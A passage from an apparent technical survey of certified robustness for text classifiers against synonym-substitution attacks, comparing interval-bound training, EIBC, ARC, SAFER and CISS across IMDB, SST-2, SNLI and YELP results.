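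The baseline's accuracy under attack on IMDB is 1.8 points below its certified accuracy, a difference small enough to be sampling error with 1,000 reviews.

With EIBC and normal training, IBP certifies 72.37% of the reviews, only 4.4 points fewer than with interval-bound training. The network never trained on the worst-case loss, so the word vectors alone can provide much of the certified robustness. This depends on stopping early, because certified accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues continued normal training beyond one pass. The vectors were frozen by then, so the decline must come from the other weights, which normal training does not constrain.

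EIBC also helps against synonyms that were missing from training. Wang and colleagues trained on a random part of each synonym set and tested against the whole set. As that part shrank, the certified accuracy of plain interval-bound training fell quickly, while that of EIBC with normal training stayed relatively stable. This is probably because pulling a word towards one synonym also brings it closer to that synonym's neighbours, including those left out of training.

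The experiments do not separate the effects of EIBC's two changes. EIBC adds a loss that shrinks the boxes, and it trains every word's vector, whereas the baseline keeps the public vectors fixed and transforms them with one shared layer. Interval-bound training with trained vectors but no EIBC loss would show how much each change contributes.

### How much of the clean loss remains

Wang and colleagues do not report clean accuracy for EIBC with interval-bound training, but it must be at least as high as the certified accuracy, which is 84.78% on IMDB. Bouri and colleagues reprint a clean accuracy of 89.7% for a normally trained CNN, so EIBC with interval-bound training loses at most 4.9 points, compared with 8.0 for interval-bound training alone.

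The 4.9 points also include any reviews that an attack can cause the network to misclassify or that IBP cannot verify, so the clean loss is probably smaller. The network still classified 86.1% of the sample correctly under the genetic attack. Its clean accuracy on that sample must be at least as high, so the clean loss should be at most about 3.6 points, give or take a point of sampling error.

This comparison combines results from different networks and depends on the vocabulary. Wang and colleagues keep many words that Jia and colleagues delete from the reviews. With the smaller vocabulary, interval-bound training reaches a certified accuracy of 82.40% with EIBC and 76.16% without it, so EIBC adds 6.2 points instead of 8.1. The normally trained CNN of Jia and colleagues, which also uses the smaller vocabulary, has a clean accuracy of 89%. Compared with that CNN, the remaining clean loss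 could be as high as 6.6 points.

On SST-2 the minimum for clean accuracy is too low to be useful. The small, normally trained networks described earlier classify up to about 85% of unmodified sentences correctly, so with a certified accuracy of 76.95%, clean accuracy could have fallen by up to 8 points. Interval-bound training without EIBC lowered it by only 3 to 5 points in those earlier experiments.

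Wang and colleagues report clean accuracy only in a graph, which plots clean and certified accuracy against the cap α for EIBC with normal training on IMDB. When α is small, all words lie close together, so the boxes are narrow and certified accuracy is close to clean accuracy. Both are lower, though, because the network distinguishes the words less well, and clean accuracy drops sharply as α approaches 0. Raising α restores clean accuracy, but beyond a certain point the boxes widen and certified accuracy falls.

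The graph therefore shows a trade-off within EIBC, but leaves the question open for interval-bound training. Wang and colleagues also gave the ordinary loss no weight at the end of that training, which favours certified accuracy over clean accuracy. A lower final weight on the worst-case loss might recover some of the clean accuracy still lost.

### Synonym chains

The boxes cannot all shrink to zero width because chains of synonyms connect words with opposite meanings. A series of neighbours leads from "good" to "bad", even though neither is in the other's synonym set. Suppose this chain has five links and the two words must differ by 2 in some coordinate for the classifier to separate them. Then at least one pair of neighbours differs by 0.4 or more in that coordinate, and at least one box must be that wide whatever word vectors are used.

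Such a chain can lead to errors even when the bounds are exact. Suppose an invented classifier adds up a score for each word, with 1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and five steps of 0.4 between them. Interval bounds on this sum are exact because each word contributes separately. A review that contains "good" six times and "bad" four times scores 2, so the classifier labels it positive. An attacker who replaces every "good" with the next word in the chain lowers the score by 2.4, to −0.4, which changes the label. A better proof method cannot certify this review, because an allowed substitution does change its label.

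Jia and colleagues counted 25,611 words that have neighbours, and chains of neighbours connect 19,122 of them (75%) in a single group that includes both "good" and "bad". Merging all linked words, as Dong and colleagues did in one classifier, shrinks the boxes to zero width but loses much of the clean accuracy.

EIBC limits this collapse by pushing words away from randomly chosen ones. It draws these from the whole vocabulary, so it rarely pushes "good" away from "bad", but it pulls each of the two towards its synonyms every time that word appears in a review.

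A chain limits a classifier that scores words separately more than it limits one that reads them in context, because the classifier that uses context can tell reviews with opposite labels apart by their combinations of words.

### Swaps that change the sentiment

Even a single swap can weaken or reverse the evidence in a review. Jia and colleagues print attacks on negative reviews in which "marred" becomes "tempered", "stink" becomes "scent", and advice to "see" a film becomes advice to "admire" it. In another review, a film "shot on a small budget" becomes one "murdered on a tiny budget", because "shot" has a second meaning that a fixed synonym set cannot exclude. All of these swaps passed the language-model filter.

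In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined such lists more systematically. They took words that an attack had replaced in news articles and looked up the 30 nearest neighbours of each in a counter-fitted vector space. They compared these neighbours with WordNet, a database that lists synonyms separately for each meaning of a word.

| Relation to the original word | Average number among 30 neighbours |
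|---|---|
| Synonym in the meaning used | 0.22 |
| Synonym in another meaning | 1.01 |
| Different form of the same word | 1.55 |
| Antonym | 0 |
| None of these | 27.22 |

Counter-fitting removed direct antonyms, but it left very few dictionary synonyms. The sets used by Jia and colleagues are probably better, since they contain at most the eight nearest neighbours within a distance limit. WordNet is also a strict standard, and a word it does not list can still be an acceptable replacement in a film review.

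A dictionary alone does not solve the problem. PWWS, one of the attacks used against ASCC and interval-bound training, takes synonyms from WordNet without checking which meaning of the word applies. Chiang and Lee counted 26,600 of its swaps in news articles. Of these, 20.2% used a synonym for the word's meaning in the text, and 75.4% used a synonym for one of its other meanings. In their example, "I highly recommend it", WordNet's synonyms for "recommend" include "urge", which does not fit the sentence.

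Such swaps force a classifier to ignore useful evidence, so some accuracy would be lost even with perfect bounds. EIBC's results limit how large that loss can be on IMDB. IBP certified one network on 84.78% of the reviews, so a classifier can reach that robust accuracy despite the synonym sets. The sets can therefore account for at most about 5 points of the gap to normal clean accuracy, or about 7 with the smaller vocabulary. The rest of the 14.8-point gap that Jia and colleagues measured must come from the network, its word vectors or its training.

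Treating neighbouring words alike can also cause errors that barely show up in clean accuracy. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained the pretrained models BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, an entailment dataset similar to SNLI. They used SAFER, a method that replaces words with random synonyms during training. They then attacked the models with synonyms, which should leave the label unchanged, and with a single antonym, which should usually change it. An antonym attack succeeds when the model keeps its old answer.

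With this training, the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT fell from 36.6% to 10.6%, and clean accuracy hardly changed, going from 84.0% to 83.8%. But the success rate of antonym attacks rose from 57.5% to 63.3% for BERT and from 55.9% to 67.2% for RoBERTa. In one example, BERT was still 99.5% confident of entailment after the attack changed "Employers" to "employee" in the hypothesis.

Chen and colleagues reduced these errors by also training on antonyms, so that the model represents a sentence and its antonym variant differently. The success rate of antonym attacks on BERT fell to 34.3%, with clean accuracy at 84.7%, but synonym attacks then succeeded in 25.7% of cases. They did not test interval-bound training, so the size of the effect may differ for smaller networks with certified robustness. An antonym test would show whether EIBC's narrow boxes make a network insensitive to real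 changes in meaning.

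## Small architectures

All the interval-bound results so far come from small networks. Even with normal training, these networks are less accurate than large pretrained models, and interval-bound training lowers their accuracy further. For a user who could otherwise run a large model, the total drop in accuracy includes both differences.

### The networks and their sizes

Jia and colleagues built the first five networks in the table. Wang and colleagues used the sixth, TextCNN, in their work on word vectors. All six begin with the trainable word-vector layer described earlier. The hidden size is the number of values a layer computes at each step.

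| Network | Task | After the word vectors | Hidden size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | IMDB | average, then two layers | 100 |
| CNN | IMDB | one convolution three words wide, average, two layers | 100 |
| LSTM | IMDB | one LSTM in each direction, average, two layers | 100 |
| Bag of words | SNLI | sum over each sentence, then three layers | 100 |
| Decomposable attention | SNLI | attention between the sentences, then two layers | 300 |
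| TextCNN | IMDB, SST-2 | convolutions two, three and four words wide | 200 |

If the trainable word layer of the IMDB CNN also has 100 outputs, the network has about 70,000 trainable weights, compared with about 110 million in BERT-base.

### Accuracy lost before certification

The table below separates the accuracy lost by using a small network from the accuracy lost to interval-bound training. The first row gives rough, typical values for fine-tuned BERT-family models, which vary by a point or two with the model and tuning. The other rows repeat clean accuracies from earlier sections, rounded to whole percentages, for the IMDB CNN, the SST-2 LSTM of Xu and colleagues, and the SNLI bag-of-words model.

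| Clean accuracy (%) | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned pretrained model, roughly | 95 | 95 | 91 |
| Small network, normal training | 89 | 85 | 83 |
| Same network, interval-bound training | 81 | 80 | 79 |

On SST-2 and SNLI, using the small network reduces accuracy about twice as much as interval-bound training does. On IMDB the losses are similar, about 6 points from the small network and 8 from interval-bound training. Replacing a fine-tuned model with a certified CNN therefore lowers accuracy on unmodified reviews by about 14 points. Part of the 6-point loss arises because Jia and colleagues delete words from the reviews, whereas a fine-tuned model normally reads the whole text.

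The models in the first two rows differ in pretraining as well as size. The large models were pretrained on a great deal of general text, whereas the small networks take only their word vectors from such text. A more elaborate design does not make up for this. The small transformer that Xu and colleagues trained on SST-2 has the same basic design as BERT, but reached only 82.0% with normal training, 2.9 points less than their LSTM. Jia and colleagues describe combining provable robustness with state-of-the-art clean accuracy as an open problem.

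### Why a larger network helps so little

Jia and colleagues' IMDB CNN still underfit when they made it deeper or wider. Extra capacity also loosens the interval bounds, which training then has to tighten.

A simplified calculation shows how fast this looseness can grow. Take a network of affine layers without activation functions, each with n inputs and n outputs, and draw the weights at random with mean 0 and variance 1/n. This common choice keeps the values at a similar scale from layer to layer. If every input interval has radius r, one layer gives an average output radius of

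r′ ≈ r · √(2n/π)

For n = 100, each layer multiplies the IBP radius by about 8. The bound is exact for one layer, because an attacker who controls every input can reach it. After two layers, IBP gives a radius of about 64r, but the true radius is still only about 8r, because two consecutive affine layers are equivalent to a single one whose weights also have a variance of about 1/n. The computed interval is 8 times too wide after two layers and 64 times too wide after three. With 400 units per layer, these factors are 16 and 255.

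In this example, looseness grows with the square root of the width and exponentially with the depth. The calculation applies to both images and text, but only to random weights. ReLU changes the numbers, and interval-bound training gradually shrinks the intervals. Wang and colleagues note that researchers have improved interval-bound training in image classification by preventing the bounds from exploding at the start.

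Wang and colleagues trained the CNN and the larger TextCNN the same way on IMDB and compared them. TextCNN has about twelve times as many convolution weights as the CNN if the hidden size sets both the inputs and the outputs of each filter.

| Certified accuracy on IMDB (%) | CNN | TextCNN |
|---|---|---|
| Interval-bound training | 76.00 | 76.73 |
| EIBC word vectors, then normal training | 72.22 | 72.37 |
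| EIBC with interval-bound training | 84.40 | 84.78 |

The larger network gains less than one point in every row, whereas better word vectors add about eight points. TextCNN is wider than the CNN but no deeper, so the comparison does not measure the effect of depth.

### Long computation paths in LSTMs

The LSTM had the lowest certified accuracy of the IMDB networks that Jia and colleagues trained with interval bounds, at 63.0% compared with 74.2% for the CNN. The two designs are almost equally accurate with normal training, but in Yang and colleagues' experiments, interval-bound training reduced the LSTM's clean accuracy by 11.5 points and the CNN's by 8.0.

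Jia and colleagues suggest that an LSTM's bounds may be loose because its computation paths are long. At each word, an LSTM updates a memory c and an output h:

c_new = f · c_old + i · g,  h_new = o · tanh(c_new)

The gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much the network keeps, adds and passes on, and g is the new content. The network computes all four from the current word and the previous output. Because they share these inputs, they vary together, but IBP treats them as independent. It then multiplies their intervals and feeds the result into the next step.

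In an invented example, each step replaces a number s with s − 0.5s. The true result is 0.5s, so the range of possible values halves at every step. IBP bounds the two terms separately, so its interval becomes 1.5 times as wide at every step. After ten steps, the true range is about a thousandth of its original width, while the computed interval is 58 times as wide as it was at the start. An LSTM's output lies between −1 and 1, so its intervals can't grow without limit, but an interval that spans that whole range carries no information about the text. The LSTM takes one step per word, which can mean hundreds of steps for a review, whereas the CNN has the same few layers for a text of any length.

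Looseness in the final proof can explain very little of the LSTM's low score. The network's accuracy under attack was 64.7%, so a perfect proof could raise its score by at most 1.7 points. If long paths cause the low score, they must do so during training, by ruling out weights that would classify more accurately.

A small experiment by Jia and colleagues shows that interval bounds do not prevent an LSTM from retaining information. They generated random sequences of three to ten words and labeled each by whether its first and last words were the same. The attacker may replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. The LSTM has to retain the first word despite these changes, and it reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences.

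The task may suit interval bounds because the network can ignore everything the attacker changes. One part of the memory can store the first word and then keep its input gate closed, so later words barely widen the bounds. Another part can overwrite itself at every step and hold only the latest word. A sentiment classifier can't ignore the changeable words because they contain much of the evidence. The task's sequences are also far shorter than film reviews.

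Training was more delicate than on IMDB. Jia and colleagues needed a larger LSTM, with a hidden size of 300, and had to train it normally for 50 passes before introducing the worst-case loss. Without this phase, training got stuck at poor weights.

### Counting swaps inside an LSTM

The LSTM guarantees on IMDB cover swaps of every word at once. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) introduced ARC, a method that enforces a perturbation budget, which limits the number of changes to a text. ARC uses the same interval rules as Jia and colleagues for each step of the LSTM, but its bounds are narrower because it leaves out texts that exceed the limit.

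ARC keeps a separate interval for each number of swaps used so far. Let H(t, k) be the interval that contains the LSTM's state after t words and exactly k swaps. The last word is either unchanged or swapped, so

H(t, k) = join of LSTM(word t, H(t−1, k)) and LSTM(synonyms of word t, H(t−1, k−1))

The join is the smallest interval that contains both results. At the end, ARC joins the intervals for all values of k within the budget. The computation grows in proportion to the text length and the budget, even though the number of variants grows much faster.

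Joining intervals also loosens the bounds. In an example from the paper, joining the intervals [1, 2] and [10, 12] gives [1, 12], which includes the gap between them.

Zhang and colleagues trained two bidirectional LSTMs on IMDB, one for a budget of one swap and one for a budget of two. They compared these models with an LSTM trained by Jia and colleagues' method and another trained by ASCC, the adversarial method described earlier. They used ARC to compute certified accuracy for all the models, and tested every variant within the budget to compute exhaustively verified accuracy. Each budget column gives certified accuracy followed by exhaustively verified accuracy, in percent.

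| Training | Clean | One swap | Two swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval-bound, all words | 76.8 | 67.0 / 71.0 | 64.8 / 68.3 |
| ASCC, all words | 82.8 | 0.0 / 81.5 | 0.0 / 80.8 |
| ARC, one swap | 87.7 | 77.8 / 82.6 | – |
| ARC, two swaps | 86.3 | – | 71.0 / 78.2 |

An LSTM trained to withstand at most two word swaps has a clean accuracy 9.5 points higher than one trained to withstand unlimited swaps. Its clean accuracy is less than 3 points below the 89.1% that Yang and colleagues measured for a normally trained LSTM, though the two experiments may differ in other ways. Most of the LSTM's drop in accuracy on unmodified reviews therefore comes from training it to withstand swaps of every word rather than only two.

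The guarantee is correspondingly weak, because it covers only two swaps and an attacker could change more words in a long IMDB review. With two swaps, exhaustive checking also proves the ASCC network robust on 80.8% of the reviews, 2.6 points more than for the ARC network, though the ARC network has 3.5 points more clean accuracy.

A budget of three is more meaningful on SST-2 because its sentences are short. Zhang and colleagues compared the results of an ARC-trained LSTM with those Huang and colleagues had published for their CNN.

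| Three swaps, SST-2 (%) | Clean | HotFlip attack | Certified | Exhaustively verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, Huang and colleagues | 81.7 | 77.2 | 44.5 | 76.5 |
| LSTM, ARC | 83.3 | 78.3 | 73.3 | 77.9 |

The two networks are about equally robust, with differences in clean and exhaustively verified accuracy only slightly larger than their standard errors. But interval bounds certify 28.8 points more for the LSTM, despite its longer computation path. The CNN's bounds start from the region that multiplies the effect of each single swap by three, whereas the LSTM's bounds come from ARC, which counts the swaps. When few swaps are allowed, counting them accurately can matter more than a short computation path.

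The bounds still get looser as more changes are allowed. Zhang and colleagues trained an SST-2 LSTM against up to two synonym swaps combined with up to two duplicated words, then tested it with other budgets. Certified accuracy was 3.6 points below exhaustively verified accuracy with one change of each kind, 8.6 points below with two of each, and 12.4 points below with three.

More precise bounds for the LSTM's own operations are slow to compute. POPQORN, an earlier verifier, bounds the LSTM's products with planes instead of intervals. On 100 SST-2 sentences with a budget of three, it certified 28% for a normally trained LSTM, compared with 5% for ARC. For the ARC-trained LSTM, POPQORN certified 22% and ARC 67%, though POPQORN crashed on 45% of those sentences. POPQORN took 12.7 minutes per sentence, while ARC took 0.17 seconds. POPQORN also accepts only a ball around each word vector, which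 is a poor fit for a list of synonyms.

*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) also identifies the LSTM's nonlinear operations as the main difficulty. Its verifier, PROVER, bounds them with linear functions that it adjusts for each input. The paper applies PROVER to speech recognition.

### Mixing search with intervals

Before ARC, the same researchers had trained small CNNs without trying to prove them robust. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, combined synonym swaps with duplicating words and deleting common words such as "the". Their method, A3T, first searches for harmful deletions or duplications, then computes interval bounds over the synonym swaps of the texts it finds. The search can miss the worst text and the intervals can overestimate the harm, so the resulting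 loss may be too low or too high and does not prove robustness.

The SST-2 tests in both papers allow up to two changes of each kind. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by exhaustively verified accuracy, in percent. The A3T row shows the version with the more thorough search.

| Network and training | Deletions and swaps | Duplications and swaps |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, normal | 82.4 / 64.4 | 82.4 / 47.9 |
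| CNN, adversarial | 80.8 / 68.3 | 80.8 / 56.0 |
| CNN, A3T | 79.9 / 71.2 | 79.0 / 62.7 |
| LSTM, normal | 84.6 / 68.9 | 84.6 / 55.1 |
| LSTM, adversarial | 84.0 / 74.6 | 82.5 / 62.0 |
| LSTM, ARC | 82.5 / 77.0 | 80.2 / 64.0 |

The LSTM trained with ARC is the most robust network in both columns, but much of its lead over the CNN trained with A3T comes from the architecture. With deletions and swaps, it leads by 5.8 points, but the LSTM is already 4.5 points ahead of the CNN when both are trained normally. With duplications and swaps, A3T improves the CNN by 14.8 points, while ARC improves the LSTM by only 8.9.

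ARC's proofs cover 72.5% of the sentences when the perturbations include deletions and 55.4% when they include duplications. Zhang and colleagues also tested how training for these proofs affects accuracy on the same LSTM. During training, they used intervals only for the duplications and tried every synonym swap. Clean accuracy rose from 80.2% to 82.6% and exhaustively verified accuracy from 64.0% to 66.7%, but certified accuracy fell to 15.9%. The gain in exhaustively verified accuracy is less than two standard errors. With deletions instead of duplications, the same change raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points and lowered exhaustively verified accuracy by 8.4 points.

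### Attention

Decomposable attention gives each word in one sentence a summary of the related words in the other. The network scores every pair of words, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The summary is the weighted average of the other sentence's word vectors.

IBP bounds each attention weight separately and so ignores that the weights sum to 1. Suppose a hypothesis word attends to two premise words, and both have the value 1 in some coordinate. Their weighted average is then 1 whatever the weights are. If synonym swaps let each score vary between 0 and 1, Jia and colleagues' rule for softmax gives each weight a lower limit of 0.27 and an upper limit of e/(e + 1), or 0.73. Adding these limits gives an average between 0.54 and 1.46, so the summary of the premise becomes uncertain even though the attacker cannot change the premise.

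In Dong and colleagues' comparison on SNLI, the attention model did no better than the bag-of-words model under interval-bound training. Its certified accuracy was 0.3 points lower, which is within sampling error, and its clean accuracy was 2.3 points lower.

Certified training is still possible with attention. The small SST-2 transformer of Xu and colleagues lost slightly less clean accuracy than their LSTM and had about the same certified accuracy.

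Transformers apply attention within a single text, which makes the bounds harder to compute. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) attributes this to the network multiplying uncertain quantities together and to the result at each position depending on the words at other positions. Shi, Zhang and colleagues addressed both problems with linear bounds in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020). A later verifier, DeepT, uses zonotopes, shapes that record how activations vary together. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023), DeepT was designed specifically for synonym swaps in transformers. Both methods verify a network after training, so they can extend the proofs but cannot recover clean accuracy lost in training.

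## Fine-tuned pretrained models

A fine-tuned BERT is several points more accurate than the small networks on unmodified text, so certifying it could in principle recover much of the lost accuracy, but interval-bound training has not achieved this. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, by Zhao, Ma and colleagues, lists "N.A." for Jia and colleagues' method on BERT, on both IMDB and YELP, a dataset of business reviews, because the bounds became too loose to use. Researchers certifying BERT have therefore mostly turned to randomized smoothing, which derives a statistical guarantee from a vote over many altered copies of a text.

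### Why interval bounds fail on BERT

Interval methods first run into difficulty with BERT before the first layer, when the text is split into tokens. BERT splits rarer words into several tokens and gives each its own vector and position. For example, it reads "good" as one token but its synonym "first-rate" as three ("first", the hyphen and "rate"). Swapping them moves every later token by two positions, so no box at a single position can contain both variants. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) cites the existing interval methods' dependence on whole-word vectors as a reason they do not apply to subword models. A designer could drop all synonyms that split differently, but the proof would then cover fewer swaps.

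In each layer, attention compares tokens by multiplying a query vector from one token by a key vector from another. Synonym swaps make both vectors uncertain. If a coordinate of the query and the matching coordinate of the key both equal x, and x lies between −1 and 1, their product is x² and lies between 0 and 1. IBP treats the two coordinates as independent, so it computes limits of −1 and 1. BERT-base adds 64 such products and divides the sum by 8 to get an attention score. If every coordinate lies between −1 and 1, the IBP interval for the score runs from −8 to 8.

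Softmax turns these scores into attention weights. With two tokens and score intervals from −8 to 8, the lower limit of each weight is about one in nine million and the upper limit is almost 1, so the bounds allow almost any split of attention between the tokens. As in decomposable attention, IBP ignores that the weights sum to 1, and the resulting error grows with the length of the text. If 200 tokens all have values between 0.9 and 1.1 in some coordinate, IBP gives limits close to 0 and 220 for their weighted average. A rule that used this constraint on the weights would keep the average between 0.9 and 1.1, but it still would not determine which tokens contribute most to it.

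BERT then normalises each vector by subtracting the mean of its coordinates and dividing by their standard deviation. For a vector (a, −a) with a between 0.1 and 1, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is a, so the first coordinate always becomes 1. IBP treats the coordinate and its divisor as independent, so even when given the exact mean, it computes limits of 0.1 and 10. The upper limit grows as the smallest possible divisor approaches zero.

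BERT-base repeats these operations in 12 layers. In the previous section's random-weight example, each further affine map multiplied the looseness by √(2n/π), where n is the number of inputs. This factor is about 22 for BERT's 768 units, so the four affine maps that a single layer applies in sequence would make its intervals more than 10,000 times too wide. This is only a rough illustration, because BERT's weights are not random and normalisation changes the scale, but Zhao and colleagues also attribute the failure to bounds that loosen exponentially with depth.

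The technique that helped the small networks most also can't be used with BERT. Jia and colleagues placed the box after a trainable layer that processed each word separately, but BERT's first attention step already mixes information from the whole text. A box placed after that step would have to contain the results of every combination of swaps, about 10³¹ for a median IMDB review, which is too many to compute. The box therefore has to go at the input, before all 12 layers.

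Training might in principle shrink the intervals, as it did for the CNN. But BERT's pretraining did not limit them, so fine-tuning starts from weights for which the worst-case loss is probably too large to guide training. The bag-of-words model of Jia and colleagues lost 22 points of certified accuracy when it was trained almost normally before full-size boxes were introduced, and a pretrained model is a more extreme case because all of its pretraining comes first. Weights small enough to certify might also retain little of what BERT learned. Xu and colleagues certified a small transformer on SST-2, but they trained it from scratch.

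### Deterministic verification of transformers

The more precise transformer verifiers mentioned earlier remove some of this looseness. The linear bounds in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* cover only small changes to the vectors of one or two words, but DeepT can also cover full synonym sets.

Model size remains an obstacle to certification. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) includes DeepT among the methods that work only if the layers are few and small enough, and says that few methods of this kind can tightly certify models as large as BERT. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) still finds traditional certification hard to apply to large language models because of the number of parameters and the computation required. It adds that users of commercial models usually cannot see the weights, which any layer-by-layer proof needs.

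### A guarantee from a vote

Randomized smoothing needs only the labels that a model returns. It makes many randomly altered copies of a text, runs the model on each and outputs the most common label. If a synonym swap in the original text changes the mix of copies only slightly, a label with a clear majority remains the most common.

SAFER, the method of Ye and colleagues, uses two sets for each word. The synonym set contains the replacements the attacker can use. The perturbation set, usually larger, contains the words SAFER uses to make random copies of the input. To build it, SAFER takes all words connected to the original by a chain of synonyms and keeps the K nearest, with K set to 100 by default. To make each copy, SAFER replaces every word with a member of its perturbation set, chosen uniformly at random.

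If an attacker replaces "great" with "superb", the copies draw from the perturbation set of "superb" instead. Let o be the share of words that the two sets have in common, taking the worst synonym for each word. A random draw falls into the common part with probability o, and in that case the swap makes no difference. When the attacker may swap R words, the share of votes for any label can therefore change by at most

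D = 1 − o₁ × o₂ × … × o_R

The correct label's score can fall by up to D and the next-highest label's score can rise by up to D, so the proof succeeds if the correct label leads by more than 2D.

Suppose the correct label gets 95% of the votes and the only other label gets 5%, a lead of 0.90. With 20 replaceable words and an overlap of 98% for each, D is 0.33 and the proof succeeds. With 33 such words, D is 0.49 and the proof fails because 2D, at 0.97, exceeds the lead. Certifying long reviews therefore requires nearly identical perturbation sets. This is often the case in SAFER, because when a group of linked synonyms has no more than K members, every member has the whole group as its perturbation set. The overlap is then 100%, and swapping these words does not affect the vote.

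Nobody can run the model on every possible copy, so Ye and colleagues draw 5,000 and allow for sampling error. For C labels, n copies and an error probability δ, they require

observed lead − 2D > 2√((ln(1/δ) + ln C) / (2n))

With two labels and δ = 1%, the right-hand side is 0.046. The 20-word example still passes, since 0.90 − 0.66 leaves 0.24.

A certificate from this procedure is weaker than one from IBP. Each text that does not meet the condition has up to a 1% chance of appearing to meet it in the sample. On the IMDB results below, such errors should raise certified accuracy by less than 0.2 points on average, so they hardly affect comparisons between methods, but they matter more to someone relying on one particular certificate. The guarantee also applies only to the vote over all possible copies, so a finite sample can still give the wrong answer if an attack leaves the correct label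 narrowly ahead in that vote.

Ye and colleagues prove that their bound is the best possible given only the vote shares of the two leading labels, because some classifier with the same shares would lose the full D. A real BERT may be far more stable than that classifier, but a method that treats it as a black box cannot use this extra stability to improve the bound.

### SAFER on IMDB

The size K of the perturbation sets controls how much clean accuracy SAFER loses. The table shows results in percent for a CNN. Ye and colleagues tested on 1,250 randomly chosen IMDB reviews and let the attacker replace every word.

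| K | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.47 | 88.48 | 88.09 | 84.83 | 67.54 |
| Certified accuracy | 65.58 | 77.32 | 81.16 | 79.98 | 65.13 |
| Gap | 22.9 | 11.2 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 2.4 |

Small sets leave the text almost intact, but a swap can greatly change the mix of copies. Large sets make the vote stable but mix in words with other meanings. At K = 1,000, the smoothed CNN behaves much like Dong and colleagues' classifier that merged all linked synonyms, whose clean and robust accuracy were both 71.3%.

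At the best setting, the smoothed CNN has a clean accuracy of 88.1%, close to the 89% of Jia and colleagues' normally trained CNN. Interval-bound training lowered that network's clean accuracy to 81%. Most of the accuracy lost with SAFER is the 6.9-point gap between clean and certified accuracy. Ye and colleagues did not attack the smoothed CNN, so it is unclear how much of this gap comes from real errors and how much from reviews that the bound fails to cover.

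With BERT, certified accuracy rises to 87.35%. A normally fine-tuned BERT had a clean accuracy of 91% in the same paper and fell to 20.1% under a word-substitution attack. Certified accuracy is therefore less than 4 points below normal clean accuracy, partly because the synonym table is easier. Interval-bound training certifies 79.74% with this table but only 68.60% in tests by Zhao and colleagues, who used Jia and colleagues' larger table without the language-model filter. Ye and colleagues report no clean accuracy for the smoothed BERT.

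BERT supplied fixed features, and only the top layer was trained on the randomly altered texts. Fine-tuning the whole model on them might have worked better.

The gap is small on IMDB but not on every task. On Amazon reviews with five labels, SAFER reached a certified accuracy of 24.92% with a CNN, and interval-bound training reached 14.00%.

Zhao and colleagues describe a much larger loss of clean accuracy for SAFER, from 96% to 82%, as they increased its noise. They attribute this loss to chains of synonyms, which link semantically unrelated words in SAFER's noise. They do not name the dataset, but it is probably YELP. Their normal BERT has a clean accuracy of just over 92% on IMDB, too low for a curve that starts at 96%, and SAFER's certified accuracy on YELP is 80.63%, which is consistent with a clean accuracy of 82%. The 14-point drop should therefore not count as a result for IMDB.

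### CISS: adding noise after a small encoder

Zhao and colleagues avoid random word swaps by adding the noise further inside the network. Their method, Causal Intervention by Semantic Smoothing (CISS), first passes the text through a small CNN, the encoder. IBP is precise enough for this network and gives limits for each number in its output. From these they compute R̂, an upper limit on how far any combination of synonym swaps can move the output. If dᵢ is the largest possible change in the i-th number, then

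R̂ = √(d₁² + d₂² + …)

CISS adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the output, and BERT classifies many noisy copies. A second small CNN sits between the two because BERT expects word vectors as its input. If the correct label wins with a probability of at least p, where p is above ½, no movement shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the majority. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. A text gets a certificate if R is at least R̂.

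With σ = 1 and p = 0.95, R is 1.64. If the encoder outputs four numbers and swaps can change each by at most 0.5, R̂ is 1, which is less than R, so the proof succeeds. With 100 such numbers, R̂ is 5, and the proof fails even if the vote is unanimous. Zhao and colleagues use 30,000 noisy copies and an error probability of 0.1% per text, so a unanimous vote supports only p = 0.99977, which limits R to about 3.5 when σ = 1.

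Training therefore has to keep the encoder's output stable. The training loss adds a penalty, weighted by γ, whenever R does not exceed R̂ by a margin m. In a quicker test on IMDB with fewer copies, raising γ from 0.25 to 4 increased certified accuracy from 48.13% to 75.25%. The noise level made almost no difference on YELP, where certified accuracy stayed between 90.1% and 90.5% for σ from 0.5 to 4. One would expect this if the encoder can scale its output to match the noise.

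The comparison below uses the same synonym table for every method and does not limit the number of swaps. The attack is the search from ASCC. All figures are percentages.

| Method | YELP, attack | YELP, certified | IMDB, attack | IMDB, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, normal training | 50.09 | – | 5.68 | – |
| CNN, interval-bound | 84.45 | 83.81 | 74.80 | 68.60 |
| BERT, SAFER | 80.63 | 80.63 | 69.20 | 69.20 |
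| BERT, CISS | 91.72 | 90.58 | 78.29 | 76.45 |

SAFER's accuracy under attack equals its certified accuracy to two decimal places on both datasets. An attack would normally leave some uncertified texts correctly classified, so the two figures may not be separate measurements.

On IMDB, BERT with SAFER has a certified accuracy only 0.6 points higher than the small interval-bound CNN, even though it starts from a better model. BERT with CISS is 7.9 points higher than the CNN. A normally trained BERT reaches about 92% accuracy, and certified accuracy is roughly 16 points below that with CISS and 23 points below with SAFER. The interval-bound CNN's certified accuracy is about 20 points below the 89% accuracy of a normally trained CNN.

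Zhao and colleagues show the clean accuracy of CISS only as a curve. If they measured it on the same reviews they attacked, it must be at least 78.29%, so CISS loses at most about 14 points on unmodified text. Some loss is hard to avoid with this design because BERT receives only a noisy version of what the encoder kept, and it cannot recover evidence that the encoder removed to make synonyms look alike.

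### Guarantees for a limited amount of change

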